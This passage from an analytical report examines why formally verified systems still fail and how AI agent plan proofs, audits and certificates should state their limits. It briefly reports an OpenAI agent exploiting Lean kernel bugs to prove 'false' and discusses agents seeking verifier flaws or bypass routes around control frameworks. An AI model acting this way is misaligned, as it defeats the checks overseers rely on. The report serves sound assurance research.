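Tests with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, found bugs in the middle end, where a compiler optimises the program, of every compiler tested except CompCert. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no mistranslations, despite about six years of processor time spent looking. CompCert's main developer had by then extended the proof to more of the front end, partly in response to bug reports from these tests. Csmith's programs contained no strings, floating-point numbers, recursion or dynamic memory allocation, so the result does not cover those features.

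### The Wi-Fi handshake

Before a laptop sends data over protected Wi-Fi, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh encryption key. In *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS*, He, Sundararajan and colleagues (2005) gave a formal proof of the standard that includes this handshake. They report that the proof also holds for various ways of recovering from failures.

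Twelve years later, Vanhoef and Piessens showed in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* that a device could install the same key more than once. Each installation resets a counter that supplies a number for encrypting each message. The encryption is safe only if no number is used twice with the same key, but after a reset the numbers repeat.

This finding does not contradict the proof. A white paper, also titled *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, explains that the earlier proofs established that the key stays secret and that each side confirms the other's identity. Both remain true, but the proofs "do not model when a negotiated key should be installed". In the model, a device that installs the key once is therefore no different from one that installs it twice, although only the first is safe. Of all the cases here, this unmodelled behaviour is closest to the example of the synchronised laptop.

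Once the gap was known, *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* presented the first model detailed enough to detect the problem, covering the handshake, the encryption that follows, and how they interact. The model reproduces the weakness when the patches are left out. The paper also proves that the keys stay secret once the patches are added, which was the first formal argument that they worked.

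### False assurance in cryptographic libraries

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), the most detailed recent audit, describes 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, two cryptographic libraries from the company Cryspen. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were three wrong specifications and one false proof.

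Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, had defended the company's approach in February 2026, after Kobeissi's first findings. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) describes the record of HACL*, an older library he helped develop. Its developers generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly from 245,000 lines of verified code, and the library also contains 1,800 lines of unverified C. In nine years, the developers found two bugs in the specifications. Users more often found bugs in the unverified C, while large verified parts stayed free of bugs. Bhargavan added that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code.

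Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, replied with *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), which describes three bugs. One specification used the wrong constant for rounding, so decompressing 0 gave 832 instead of 0 in one setting. Another specification left out a step of the encryption. The third bug was a lemma stating that certain 12-bit numbers always fit into one bit.

All three survived because nobody had run the relevant checks. The build system accepted some modules without checking them, and no automated run in the repository turned on full checking. Even so, the documentation listed the file with the false lemma as fully verified. The false lemma counts as a tool failure because a working check should have rejected it.

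In both specification bugs, the code was correct and disagreed with the specification, so a complete proof would have failed and somebody would have noticed. Symbolic Software's argument that even complete proofs would only have shown that the code meets the wrong specification therefore can't be right for these two bugs. They are better evidence against claiming unchecked proofs than against proofs. The two companies have a commercial interest in the dispute, but anyone can check the number 832 by hand.

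Kobeissi also compared the libraries with Amazon's verified cryptographic code and found the same types of failure there. The projects differed in how well they documented what was verified and whether they ran the proofs automatically.

A second study concerned hax, the program that translates libcrux's code into a form the prover can handle. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) describes five small programs written to expose gaps in the translation, three of which passed full verification:

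- In one, the code set a bit to 1, and an annotation told the prover to assume that the bit was 0. Anything follows from a contradiction, so every later claim in that function verified. This is a false assumption.
- In another, the prover assumed that the program stops if a number gets too large. The released version carries on with a wrong number, so this assumption is false too.
- The third was correct, but the model did not describe the result of rotating the bits of a number. A version that rotated them by the wrong amount would also have passed, which makes this unmodelled behaviour.

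The company built these examples to pass, so they show what can go wrong but not how often it does.

### Programs proved correct in Lean

In one recent project, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a compression library, and proved it correct in Lean, the proof language from earlier sections. One of the main theorems is that for any data *x* smaller than one gigabyte, at any compression level ℓ:

$$\mathrm{decompress}(\mathrm{compress}(x,\ell)) = x$$

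On its own, this would be true of a program that didn't compress anything, but lean-zip has further proofs about the compression format.

In April 2026, the blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reported an attempt to break a program verified in Lean. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation so that the AI agent testing the code wouldn't know it was verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers, which feed software large numbers of altered inputs, for about 19 hours and 105,823,818 executions. It found no memory errors in the application code.

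Two bugs found in testing lean-zip, a verified program written in Lean, were outside its proofs. One was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program relies on. The other was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, about which nobody had proved anything. A 156-byte file that listed its contents as several exabytes of data made the program request that much memory and crash.

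The earlier bound of about 3/n for n clean runs doesn't apply to fuzzing, because fuzzers build new inputs from earlier ones to reach unusual parts of the code. This helps them find bugs, but it means you can't estimate a failure rate from their results.

Lean's proof checker has also had bugs. The release notes for Lean 4.32.1 (2026) describe an error in the kernel, the small program that checks every proof. A malicious program running in the same process could make the kernel accept a proof of "false", from which any theorem follows. The notes add that such a program could already cheat in simpler ways, and that the error did not affect Lean's recommended method for checking untrusted proofs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a very short invalid proof that Lean marked as correct because of a bug in every stable version up to 4.33.1. According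 to *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026), version 4.34.0 fixed three soundness bugs that OpenAI had reported after adversarial testing by AI. An OpenAI agent had used one of these bugs to produce two different proofs of "false".

Wrong specifications are probably a more common danger. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) reports on an AI-assisted audit of a benchmark for writing verified programs in Lean, and lists 80 entries with faulty reference specifications. In one, an "or" that should be an "and" removes the requirement that the result be the longest element. In another, the program can return nothing and still satisfy the specification.

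### The failures by cause

The next table leaves out CompCert's crashes and the programs that Symbolic Software built as demonstrations.

| Case | Unmodelled behaviour | False assumption | Wrong specification | Faulty tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar | 1 | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| CompCert | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Wi-Fi handshake | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| libcrux and hpke-rs | 0 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
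| lean-zip | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Lean's proof checker | 0 | 0 | 0 | at least 4 |
| Lean benchmark | 0 | 0 | 80 | 0 |

Some of these choices are debatable. Verdi's stack overflow could count as a false assumption about memory, and IronFleet's developers would dispute one of the two wrong specifications in the first row.

Excluding the benchmark, false assumptions account for about 60% of the failures. Unmodelled behaviour is rare in the table, but this is weak evidence of how common it is, because the researchers were looking for software bugs, which have a location in the code and a developer to report them to. A harm like the loss on the colleague's laptop has neither and would probably never appear in a bug tracker. The Wi-Fi problem went unnoticed for 12 years after the proof, although the protocol is one of the most widely used in the world.

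### From software to agent plans

The proved parts held up well in most of these cases. Testers found no protocol errors in the three distributed systems after months of searching, no optimisation errors in CompCert after years of processor time, and no memory errors in the code of lean-zip after 105 million executions. Different people used different methods on different kinds of software, so luck is unlikely to explain all of these results. It is reasonable to expect a plan with a complete, sound proof to break its formal policy very rarely within the model.

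The samples are small and selected, though. People verify software that is important and easy to specify, and auditors choose targets where they expect to find flaws. Nobody has drawn a random sample of verified programs, so we can't estimate a failure rate from the counts.

It's also uncertain how far the good results carry over to agents. Fonseca and colleagues found that the unproved code at the interface usually came to a few hundred lines, compared with tens of thousands for each whole system. For an agent the proportions are reversed, since the drafts plan has seven lines while the file server and mail service behind its four tools may have millions. If failures concentrate at the interface between proved and unproved parts, verifying a plan covers far less code and leaves far more interface where failures can occur.

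Developers of verified software can also test that interface and keep it fixed. Fonseca and colleagues built tests that detect 13 of the 16 bugs they found, mostly by exercising the shim layer, the specification and the tools. Bhargavan describes a rule that developers must verify the code again before accepting any change to it. But the provider of a remote tool may change it without telling the agent's operator. A contract that was accurate when written can then become false even though the plan, the policy and the proof stay the same.

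Bugs in the verifier may matter more for agents as well. An honest programmer is unlikely to hit a flaw in Lean's kernel by accident. An agent that must supply a proof before it may act has a reason to look for such flaws, and OpenAI's agent has already exploited one. Fonseca and colleagues made the same point in 2017 about adversarial programmers. Rechecking each proof with a second, independent checker would help, but only against flaws that the two checkers don't share.

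## How audit and certification standards state the limits of a claim

When a verifier accepts a plan, somebody has to report the result to people who will never read the proof. Auditors have long reported to readers who can't repeat their work, so auditing standards contain rules for stating what the auditor checked, how thoroughly, and under which assumptions.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

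ISAE 3000 is the international standard for assurance work on subjects other than past financial results, such as a company's carbon emissions. An earlier version, published by the Malaysian Institute of Accountants (MIA, 2022), defines two kinds of engagement. In a *reasonable assurance* engagement, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states the conclusion positively. In a *limited assurance* engagement, the practitioner accepts a greater risk and states the conclusion negatively.

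Suppose an auditor examines whether the four tool contracts in the drafts example are complete. The positive form would be "the contracts list every effect that the tools have". The negative form would be "nothing has come to our attention to suggest that the contracts omit an effect". An auditor could truthfully write the negative form after reading the tools' code for either a month or an afternoon.

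With some invented numbers, we can calculate how much the difference matters. Suppose that 20% of such sets of contracts omit an effect, that a review finds the omission with probability d, and that it never raises a false alarm. If the review finds nothing, the chance that the contracts are still incomplete is:

$$\Pr(\text{incomplete} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{0.2\,(1-d)}{0.2\,(1-d) + 0.8}$$

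A quick review with d = 0.5 leaves a chance of about 11%, while a thorough one with d = 0.95 leaves about 1.2%. A reader who knows only that the auditor found nothing can't tell which figure applies.

The current *International Standard on Assurance Engagements (ISAE) 3000 (Revised)*, set by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, requires a limited-assurance report to summarise the work and to state that the assurance is substantially lower than in a reasonable-assurance engagement. According to MHA, a British accountancy firm, a report's main elements also include its scope and any significant inherent limitations in measuring the subject.

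MHA also says the criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. In a plan proof, the criteria are the policy. The drafts policy is neutral and easy to understand, and it gives the same answer whoever applies it. It would be hard to call complete, because complete criteria omit nothing that could reasonably be expected to affect the readers' decisions. The policy omits what matters most to a colleague who wants to know whether her work is safe. An auditor could still report on whether the agent deletes only the user's files, but would have to describe the subject that narrowly.

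### What Common Criteria evaluates

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. The developer first writes a *security target*, which defines the *target of evaluation*, the exact product and configuration that the evaluators will examine. *Developer intro to CC* (2024), a guide from the evaluation company atsec, describes the security target as the basis for agreement between developer and evaluator. The security target states which threats the product counters, why its defences work, and in what environment the evaluation is valid.

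Common Criteria separates the objectives for a product from those for its operational environment. For example, if a product is secure only in a locked room, locking the room becomes an objective for the environment. The evaluators don't visit the room. Whoever installs the product has to lock the room, and the certificate doesn't apply if they don't.

These assumptions can exclude most of the protection a buyer wants. In 2002, Windows 2000 received a certificate at the fourth of the standard's seven levels. The requirements behind it assumed well-managed, non-hostile users and only casual or accidental attempts to break in. The certificate was accurate, but it did not cover the more determined attacks that a company's server could face on the open internet.

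The seven levels, EAL1 to EAL7, rise with the work that goes into checking a product against its security target, regardless of how much that target covers. Common Criteria, the joint ISO/IEC standard (2022), describes them as predefined packages of assurance requirements. At EAL1, evaluators test the product's functions, while EAL7 also requires a formally verified design. In the drafts example, a system whose target covers only a limit of one sent email could reach EAL7. A system whose target also covers colleagues' files, their synchronised copies and their unfinished edits might only reach EAL2, but most users would still be better off with it.

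### Formal methods in aircraft software

DO-333, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011 as a supplement to DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, sets the conditions under which a proof counts as evidence for that software. The developer must use a notation with a precise mathematical meaning and justify that the method is sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it may be false. The developer must also describe and justify every assumption behind the analysis, such as the range of the input data or the behaviour of the onboard computer. A proof can replace some tests, but the developer must still run the finished program on the real hardware.

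The duty to justify assumptions would change a lot for agents. The proof of the drafts plan assumes that `list` reports each file's real owner, and the only support for this is a line in the tool's contract, which states the assumption without justifying it. Under a rule like DO-333's, somebody would have to supply evidence, for instance by reading the tool's code or comparing its results with the server's own records. That is practical when the same company runs the agent and the server, but for a remote tool, the next update could make the evidence outdated.

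### Safety cases

A safety case starts with the safety claim and treats a proof as one piece of evidence for it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them, but the debate about using them for the most advanced AI systems has only just started. A very short safety case for the drafts agent could look like this.

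| Element | In the drafts example |
|---|---|
| Claim | clearing out the old drafts will not cost any colleague their work |
| Context | one agent, the folder `/drafts`, and the four tools in their current versions |
| Argument | the agent deletes only the user's files, and no colleague depends on those |
| Evidence | the proof of the deletion rule, and the server's record of who owns what |
| Assumption | the server's record is right |
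| Defeater | a colleague synchronises the folder to her laptop |

A *defeater* is a reason to doubt some part of the case. It can challenge the claim directly, as when a colleague reports a lost file, or the evidence, as when someone shows that the build system never ran the verifier. The synchronised laptop challenges the argument, because it shows that colleagues may depend on files they don't own. The case's writers have to answer each defeater, change the system, or narrow the claim.

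A safety case states its claims in ordinary language, so it can include the laptop even though the verifier's vocabulary has no term for it. But no program can check the whole argument, so readers have to judge whether the evidence supports the claim, and the developer who wrote the case usually wants them to decide that it does. The table can also list only the defeaters that somebody has thought of.

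### seL4's account of its own proofs

*What the Proofs Assume*, published by the developers of the verified operating-system kernel seL4, is a good example of a scope statement. It is written for technical readers who know nothing about formal verification. These are the main assumptions it states.

| What the proofs assume | Details |
|---|---|
| The assembly code is correct | about 340 lines on ARM processors |
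| The boot code leaves the kernel in a correct starting state | about 1,200 lines |
| The hardware works as the formal model predicts | nobody has tampered with it, and it runs within its operating conditions |
| Other devices that can write directly to memory are absent or behave properly | their drivers need separate verification |
| The developers found all the conditions for their model of memory to hold | the proof checker does not force this list to be complete |
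| The hardware model includes every channel through which secrets could leak | known to be false |

The last row is the most unusual, because the developers state that one of their assumptions is wrong. They explain that the theorem still rules out leaks through the channels in the model, which include all storage channels inside the kernel, but not leaks through timing. For a reader who needs protection against timing attacks, this is much more useful than a warning that some channels might fall outside the model.

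The developers are just as frank in the row about memory. They had to work out by hand which conditions the kernel must meet for their simplified model of memory to be accurate. They proved that the kernel meets those conditions, but the proof would still succeed if they had missed one, so they ask readers to trust that they found them all. Every tool contract for an agent has the same weakness, but most don't include a warning about it.

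For the kernel's own code, however, the proof automatically enforces completeness, because it fails if anything is missing. According to *Which code is verified?*, a discussion on the project's forum, every C function in the verified source file has a proof, has an explicit assumption, or is never called by the kernel. For remote tools, by contrast, an agent's operator can rely only on the contracts.

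The developers regard the assumptions as an advantage because a reader can examine a short list instead of many thousands of lines of code. This is fair for 340 lines of assembly but less convincing for the hardware, where a single assumption covers everything a chip might do wrong. They give the example of a cosmic ray that changes a value in memory. They acknowledge that any proof rests on some assumptions about the physical world, which people have to check by other means.

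The seL4 developers also explain that not every property holds for every processor and configuration, and that users may expect behaviour that none of the proved properties covers. They therefore test even the verified code, in which they expect to find no mistakes, to check that the specification describes what they intended.

The project reports no functional correctness defects in about 10,000 lines of verified code since 2009. In the same period, it found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the boot code, and in its assumptions about hardware. These results are self-reported, but they agree with what outside researchers found in other verified systems. They are also good evidence for the list of assumptions, because the defects appeared where the list would lead readers to expect them.

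### What readers take from the wording

A careful scope statement helps only people who read it, and a slogan is easier to remember. In *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, Andronick discusses the slogan "the most verified microkernel". She considers it true but warns that it needs careful handling, since inappropriate claims could have serious consequences in real systems. She wants users to understand exactly what the developers proved, under which conditions, and what this means in practice.

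Accountants call the difference between what the public expects from auditors and what auditors deliver the *audit expectation gap*. In 1993, the accounting researcher Brenda Porter divided it by cause. Part of the gap comes from people expecting things that no auditor could reasonably provide. The rest comes from auditors failing to meet reasonable expectations, either because the standards require too little or because the auditors fall short of them.

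Better wording can fix only some of this. If a manager believes that a verified plan can't do any harm, which no verifier can guarantee, a clear statement of scope may correct the mistake. But it is reasonable for a manager to expect that somebody compared the tool contracts with the tools' code. If nobody did, a disclaimer would make the report accurate but leave the manager relying on unchecked contracts, so it would be better to check them.

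### Assurance levels for AI companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that develop the most advanced AI systems. Each level comes with a sample conclusion and a list of what the audit can't detect.

| Level | Length | Sample conclusion, shortened | Can't detect, for example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | weeks to a few months | three weeks of testing gave no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks | any intentional concealment |
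| AAL-2, moderate | months | the auditors reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | problems in systems they did not sample |
| AAL-3, high | years | records of computing power show no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | compromised monitoring, or several parties colluding |
| AAL-4, very high | continuous | hardware checks and cryptographic logs confirm that the company kept to agreed limits on fine-tuning | completely new ways of evading the checks |

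The AAL-1 sample is effectively a limited-assurance conclusion, though it is not labelled as one. It is worded negatively, and it gives the time spent and the kind of access, which readers need to judge how much weight to give "no evidence". The samples for AAL-2 to AAL-4 are worded positively, but they state that the company followed a procedure, disclosed its large training runs or kept to an agreement, not that its systems are safe.

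Like the levels in Common Criteria, an AAL measures confidence in a conclusion, whatever that conclusion is. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives the example of an auditor who concludes with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. So a company that advertises "AAL-3" without stating the auditor's conclusion has told its customers very little about its safety.

Audits at the higher levels don't exist yet. AAL-1 audits are possible now and might cost $300,000 to $600,000 each. An early example is a review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models commit sabotage, done by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes AAL-4 as infeasible today but says it could be ready by late 2027 if companies and governments invest heavily. It recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

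Under the proposal, a report should state its scope, what the auditors left out and why, the level of assurance, the conclusions with any reservations, and the reasoning behind them. The proposal doesn't prescribe wording for these statements. If the company refused access to something, the report should disclose the refusal, and auditors should draw unfavourable conclusions from it unless the company had a good reason.

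At AAL-4, auditors would use formally verified tools to keep records that nobody can secretly alter. The verification proof would be about the auditors' own logging software. The assurance levels have no rule for reporting a proof about what an agent will do.

*Frontier AI Auditing* discusses *abstraction errors*, in which an auditor examines one part of a company correctly but draws a wrong conclusion about the whole. This is probably the most useful part of the paper for plan verifiers. The paper describes four ways such errors can happen, and three of them have close equivalents in the drafts example.

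- The audit covers the best-behaved system, and a riskier one escapes attention. A company might verify the plans of its drafts agent while another agent uses the same server without any checks.
- Somebody changes the configuration after the audit. The provider might update `delete`, so that its contract is no longer true.
- Safe parts form an unsafe whole. The 50 agents that each kept to their own request limit still overloaded the shared database.

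The fourth is a company that secures its public product well but its own trade secrets poorly. The original finding can be true in all these cases.

*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests certificates that expire or lose their status when something important changes. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and define which changes require a new review. For a plan proof, the list could include the version of every tool. But there is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to require a new review, and an operator can't monitor the version of a remote tool if the provider doesn't publish it.

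### New laws in Illinois and California

Two American states passed laws on AI audits in 2026. Illinois requires them, while California mainly regulates the people who carry them out.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits of developers that have annual revenues above $500 million and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. They must each also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it.

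The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act's requirements, explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls. The report must also describe the method and the information the auditor reviewed, and the lead auditor must sign to certify the results. The Act doesn't define substantial compliance, set a level of assurance, or choose between a positive and a negative form of conclusion. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which could bring in the accountants' distinction indirectly, but the Act doesn't name a standard. The audit section doesn't mention formal proofs.

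Developers write their own frameworks. The Act lists ten topics that a framework must address but leaves most of the substance to the developer, who therefore writes many of the criteria for the audit. A favourable report could mean that a company kept modest promises. This resembles a proof that a plan obeys a weak policy, although an auditor, unlike a verifier, can recommend improvements to the developer's procedures.

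Developers publish only a redacted copy of the report. They may remove text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe the kind of text removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. If they remove an assumption, readers see the conclusion without one of the conditions it depends on.

The Act also bars developers from telling the public anything materially false or misleading about catastrophic risk from their most advanced models, and bars large developers from doing so about compliance with their frameworks. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. It defines catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The drafts agent's risk is far below that threshold, so the rule would apply to a company that called the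 agent "proven safe" only if the claim also misrepresented the company's compliance with its framework.

California's governor signed two bills on 9 September that CIO Dive describes as a framework for independent evaluation and audits of AI models. The first requires a state agency to set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, only registered auditors may sell or carry out the audits the bill covers. They must meet standards of independence, and members of the public can report misconduct.

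AB 1405 requires an audit report to include a signed and dated statement that the auditor conducted the audit according to the law. This statement covers only procedure, so it would be the same whatever the auditor found. According to the California Legislature's analysis of an earlier version, that version required more, including the audit's scope and objectives, its results, and the documents needed to support them. None of these requirements appear in the summary of the final law, which also doesn't mention levels of assurance or formal proofs.

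The second bill, SB 813, creates a role for independent verification organisations, which assess the risks of AI systems. According to CalMatters, the same agency must take steps to select and regulate these organisations by 1 January 2028 and convene working groups to help identify standards. The working groups could decide how an organisation should word its conclusions, including what it may claim based on a proof.

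## Wording a plan-level guarantee so that it is not read as a proof of safety

A sentence about a proof can be accurate and still mislead, because "verified" can describe either a mathematical object or a running machine. In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer accused computer scientists of confusing the two.

Fetzer distinguished two meanings of "program". It can mean an algorithm, a logical structure whose properties can be proved because they follow from definitions. It can also mean the physical process in a computer that runs the algorithm. That process depends on circuits, power supplies and other causes, so only observation can support claims about what it does. According to Fetzer, people who speak of "program verification" take the certainty of a proof about the algorithm and attach it to the computer. He accepted proofs about an *abstract machine*,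 which follows its rules by definition, but concluded that there is no completely reliable way, even in theory, to guarantee how a program will perform on a real computer.

"The plan" has the same two meanings. It can mean the seven lines of text, which a verifier can prove things about, or what happens to 40 files when the agent runs them.

Ten computer scientists, including Richard Kemmerer, protested to the journal in 1989. They called Fetzer's article ill-informed and dangerous, and said he had attacked a view nobody in the field held. They argued that verification was supposed to make software more reliable, not to give certainty about hardware. John Dobson and Brian Randell took a position in between, summed up by the title of their comment, *Program Verification: Public Image and Private Reality*.

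Fetzer was right that a proof can't make a claim about a machine certain. But a proof about a model can still justify a lot of confidence when there is good evidence that the machine matches the model, and the record of verified compilers and kernels supports this. This argument doesn't answer his complaint about language, though. If specialists know that "verified" comes with conditions and their customers don't, the two groups will understand the same sentence differently.

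This happened with Viper, a microprocessor that a British Ministry of Defence laboratory designed in the 1980s for safety-critical uses. The laboratory promoted the chip as proven to meet its specification. Avra Cohn, who had worked on the proof, pointed out that only models of a chip can be proven correct, and that the formal proof covered only some of the steps from the specification to the circuit. Charter Technologies, a company that had licensed the design, sued the Ministry in 1991 over the claims of proof, but went into liquidation before a court could decide the case.

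### Three titles and their premises

Three of the 2026 papers on verified agents have titles that a reader could easily take for claims about safety in the world.

| Paper | Words in the title | What the researchers proved | What has to be true besides |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | "Formally Verified Planning", "Safe LLM Agents" | every execution that follows a verified plan obeys the formulas | the tools behave as their contracts declare |
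| Moon and Varshney | "AI Safety Guarantees Independent of Alignment" | every event in the model obeys the framework's policy | every effect goes through the framework |
| Ciliberto and colleagues | "Commitments AI Agents Cannot Break" | the contract's clauses hold throughout execution | the tools' models cover what the tools do, and the agent has no other way to act |

All three papers state their limits, but in different places. Soteria's abstract defines safety as conforming to domain policies and correctness constraints, so a careful reader can tell that "safe" has a narrow meaning. But it doesn't mention the assumption that the contracts match the tools, which the paper states in its conclusion and an appendix.

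The appendix adds a qualification that few readers would expect from "formally verified planning". When a plan hands a decision to a language model, the verifier assumes that the answer meets a declared condition. In He and colleagues' example, a language model selects flights, and the condition is that it selects at least one and that each has enough seats. The program checks this when the plan runs, and halts if repeated attempts fail. A flight with enough seats would pass even if it left at four in the morning and involved two changes.

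"Independent of alignment" accurately describes Moon and Varshney's theorem, which covers every action that any AI could emit. Their abstract restricts the guarantee to modelled events but doesn't mention effect exclusivity, the premise that the agent has no other route to the outside world. If such a route exists, whether the AI uses it depends on the AI, and a more capable AI is more likely to find it. The guarantee for the running system therefore depends more on capability than the theorem does.

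Moon and Varshney also rank safety methods in a table and claim that theirs is the only one whose condition is formally verified. That is true of the refinement proof but not of effect exclusivity. They make this clear elsewhere by listing three ways the deployed system could fail: the proof could be wrong, an effect could bypass the framework, or the policy could leave out something people wanted. Dafny detects only a wrong proof. They conclude that a verified framework is "not a complete safety solution".

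Ciliberto and colleagues have the boldest title and the most careful abstract. In the abstract, they claim that the constraints hold and, separately, that they identify when this implies safety in the world. They also devote a section to four misreadings of their system, such as the idea that it verifies the language model. The four don't include the idea that a kept contract can't do harm, although they warn in the introduction that enforcement can't repair an agreement "that says the wrong thing".

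A title is too short to list a proof's premises, but it can name the property proved. Many people will see only the title, in a search result or on a slide, and "policy-compliant agents" takes no more words than "safe LLM agents".

### What a statement has to name

None of the auditing and certification standards described earlier prescribes how to report a proof about an agent's plan, so the following list is a proposal. Whoever writes the statement should name:

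- The plan and the verifier, with their versions, and whether anything forces the agent to follow the plan. In an example from Soteria, a user asks an agent to cancel one booking and look up another. The strict mode refuses the lookup because the plan has no such step, while the normal mode allows it.
- The policy, in ordinary words as well as formulas. Readers can't tell from "compliant" whether the agent obeys two rules or 41.
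- The effect vocabulary. A short list of the changes in the model lets a reader notice what is missing, such as copies on a laptop, even if the verifier's designers never thought of it.
- The source of the tool contracts and how somebody tested them. A contract drafted from documentation deserves less trust than one checked against code.
- The resources and isolation that the proof takes for granted, including quotas, credentials and the agent's other possible routes to the world.
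- Known hazards that the proof doesn't cover.
- A person or organisation that answers for each assumption, as Ciliberto and colleagues suggest. An assumption with no name beside it is probably one that nobody is checking.
- What ends the statement's validity, both a date and a list of changes.

The list of known hazards is the item most likely to cause trouble, because the people who write it usually want the plan to run. Colleagues who use the folder don't share that interest, and they are the ones who know about the laptop.

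### A statement for the drafts plan

Here is a complete statement for the drafts example, with invented names, dates and test results.

> On 1 October 2026, PlanCheck 2.3 proved that every execution of plan D-7 in its model obeys two rules: the agent deletes only files that are in `/drafts` and belong to the user, and it sends at most one email, to the team's address. The proof does not show that colleagues will keep all their work. The model covers reading, writing and deleting files on the server, and sending email. It leaves out copies on other devices, the content of emails, and every other kind of change. A language model drafted the four tool contracts from the providers' documentation. Our engineer compared the file tools with their code but had no access to the mail provider's code. In 300 test runs she found no undeclared change to the folder or the outbox, but she did not monitor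 the network. The result applies to a real run only if four assumptions hold. First, the agent can act only through the four tools, and our gateway blocks any call outside the plan. The operations team is responsible for this. Second, the tools do only what their contracts declare. Our engineer is responsible for the file tools and the mail provider for `send`. Third, the server reports the right owners, for which its administrator is responsible. Fourth, nobody else moves files or changes their owners during the run. Nobody has agreed to be responsible for this. We know of four hazards that the proof does not cover. Colleagues who synchronise the folder will lose their copies of the deleted files. A colleague may have written part of a file that belongs to the user. The summary may reveal confidential text. The account may run out of requests after the deletions, leaving the team without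 a summary. This statement expires on 31 October 2026, or as soon as anybody changes the plan, the rules, the verifier, a tool or a contract.

The company could have written "the plan is proved safe" instead. Every word of that sentence needs changing.

| Short version | Full version | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "the plan" | plan D-7, behind a gateway that blocks other calls | an agent that departs from the plan leaves the proof behind |
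| "is" | on 1 October, until 31 October | the present tense has no end, but a provider can change a tool at any time |
| "proved" | a named program proved it for every execution in the model | readers can ask which program, which model, and whether the two are any good |
| "safe" | two rules about deletion and email | a colleague can see that neither rule protects her copies |

The word "safe" is especially awkward because it can be technically correct and still mislead readers. In computer science, a *safety property* is any requirement that a specified thing never happens. "The agent never deletes a file that the user doesn't own" is a safety property, and so is "the program never prints the letter q". A plan proved to satisfy either rule could be called "proved safe" in this technical sense, but a colleague would reasonably take that to mean that her files will survive.

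The full version also includes information that could not be added by rewording the short one. The most useful addition is probably that nobody is responsible for changes to the folder during the run. The operator could respond by, for example, locking the folder for a minute or looking up each owner again before deleting. The full version presents the 300 clean runs together with what the engineer observed, because the bound they support does not cover network traffic.

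### A scale of claims

The scale below, also a proposal, grades how much a proof covers, from a claim about the model to a claim about outcomes. Each grade includes the earlier ones and requires the evidence for those as well.

| Grade | Claim about the drafts plan | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model | every execution in the model obeys the two rules | a complete proof, a second checker that accepts it, and a test that each rule can fail |
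| 2. Calls | the agent's real calls obey the rules, going by the contracts and the reported owners | a gateway that blocks everything outside the plan, and tests for other routes |
| 3. Effects | what the tools really do obeys the rules | checks of the tools' code and behaviour, and of the owners on record during the run |
| 4. Named harms | no colleague loses work in any of the ways on a published list | an analysis of each way, and safeguards such as keeping deleted files for 30 days |
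| 5. Outcome | the clean-up is acceptably safe | a safety case, a record of earlier runs, and somebody with the authority to accept the remaining risk |

On its own, a plan-level proof supports grade 1. Soteria's strict mode aims at grade 2. Grade 3 requires fidelity, among other things, and adding adequacy gives grade 4. Grade 5 also covers harms that nobody has listed, so no proof can establish it. The word "acceptably" also makes it a judgement about how much risk people should bear.

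The statement for plan D-7 supports grade 1, and grade 2 if the operations team has tested the gateway. It doesn't reach grade 3, since nobody watched the network and nobody is responsible for changes to the folder.

A complete description needs both a grade, which describes what is claimed, and a level like those of Common Criteria, which describes how thoroughly the claim was checked, because a company could make a grade 4 claim with little checking. On the same evidence, confidence can only fall as the grade rises. Suppose, with invented figures, that the evidence is wrong with probability 0.1% for the proof, 1% for the gateway, 5% for the tools and owners, and 10% for the list of harms. Adding these probabilities one grade at a time and subtracting each total from 100% gives the lowest possible confidence at each grade: 99.9%, 98.9%, 93.9% and 83.9%. A company that quotes 99.9% beside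 a grade 4 claim could therefore be understating its chance of being wrong by a factor of up to 161.

### Certificates that list what is unproved

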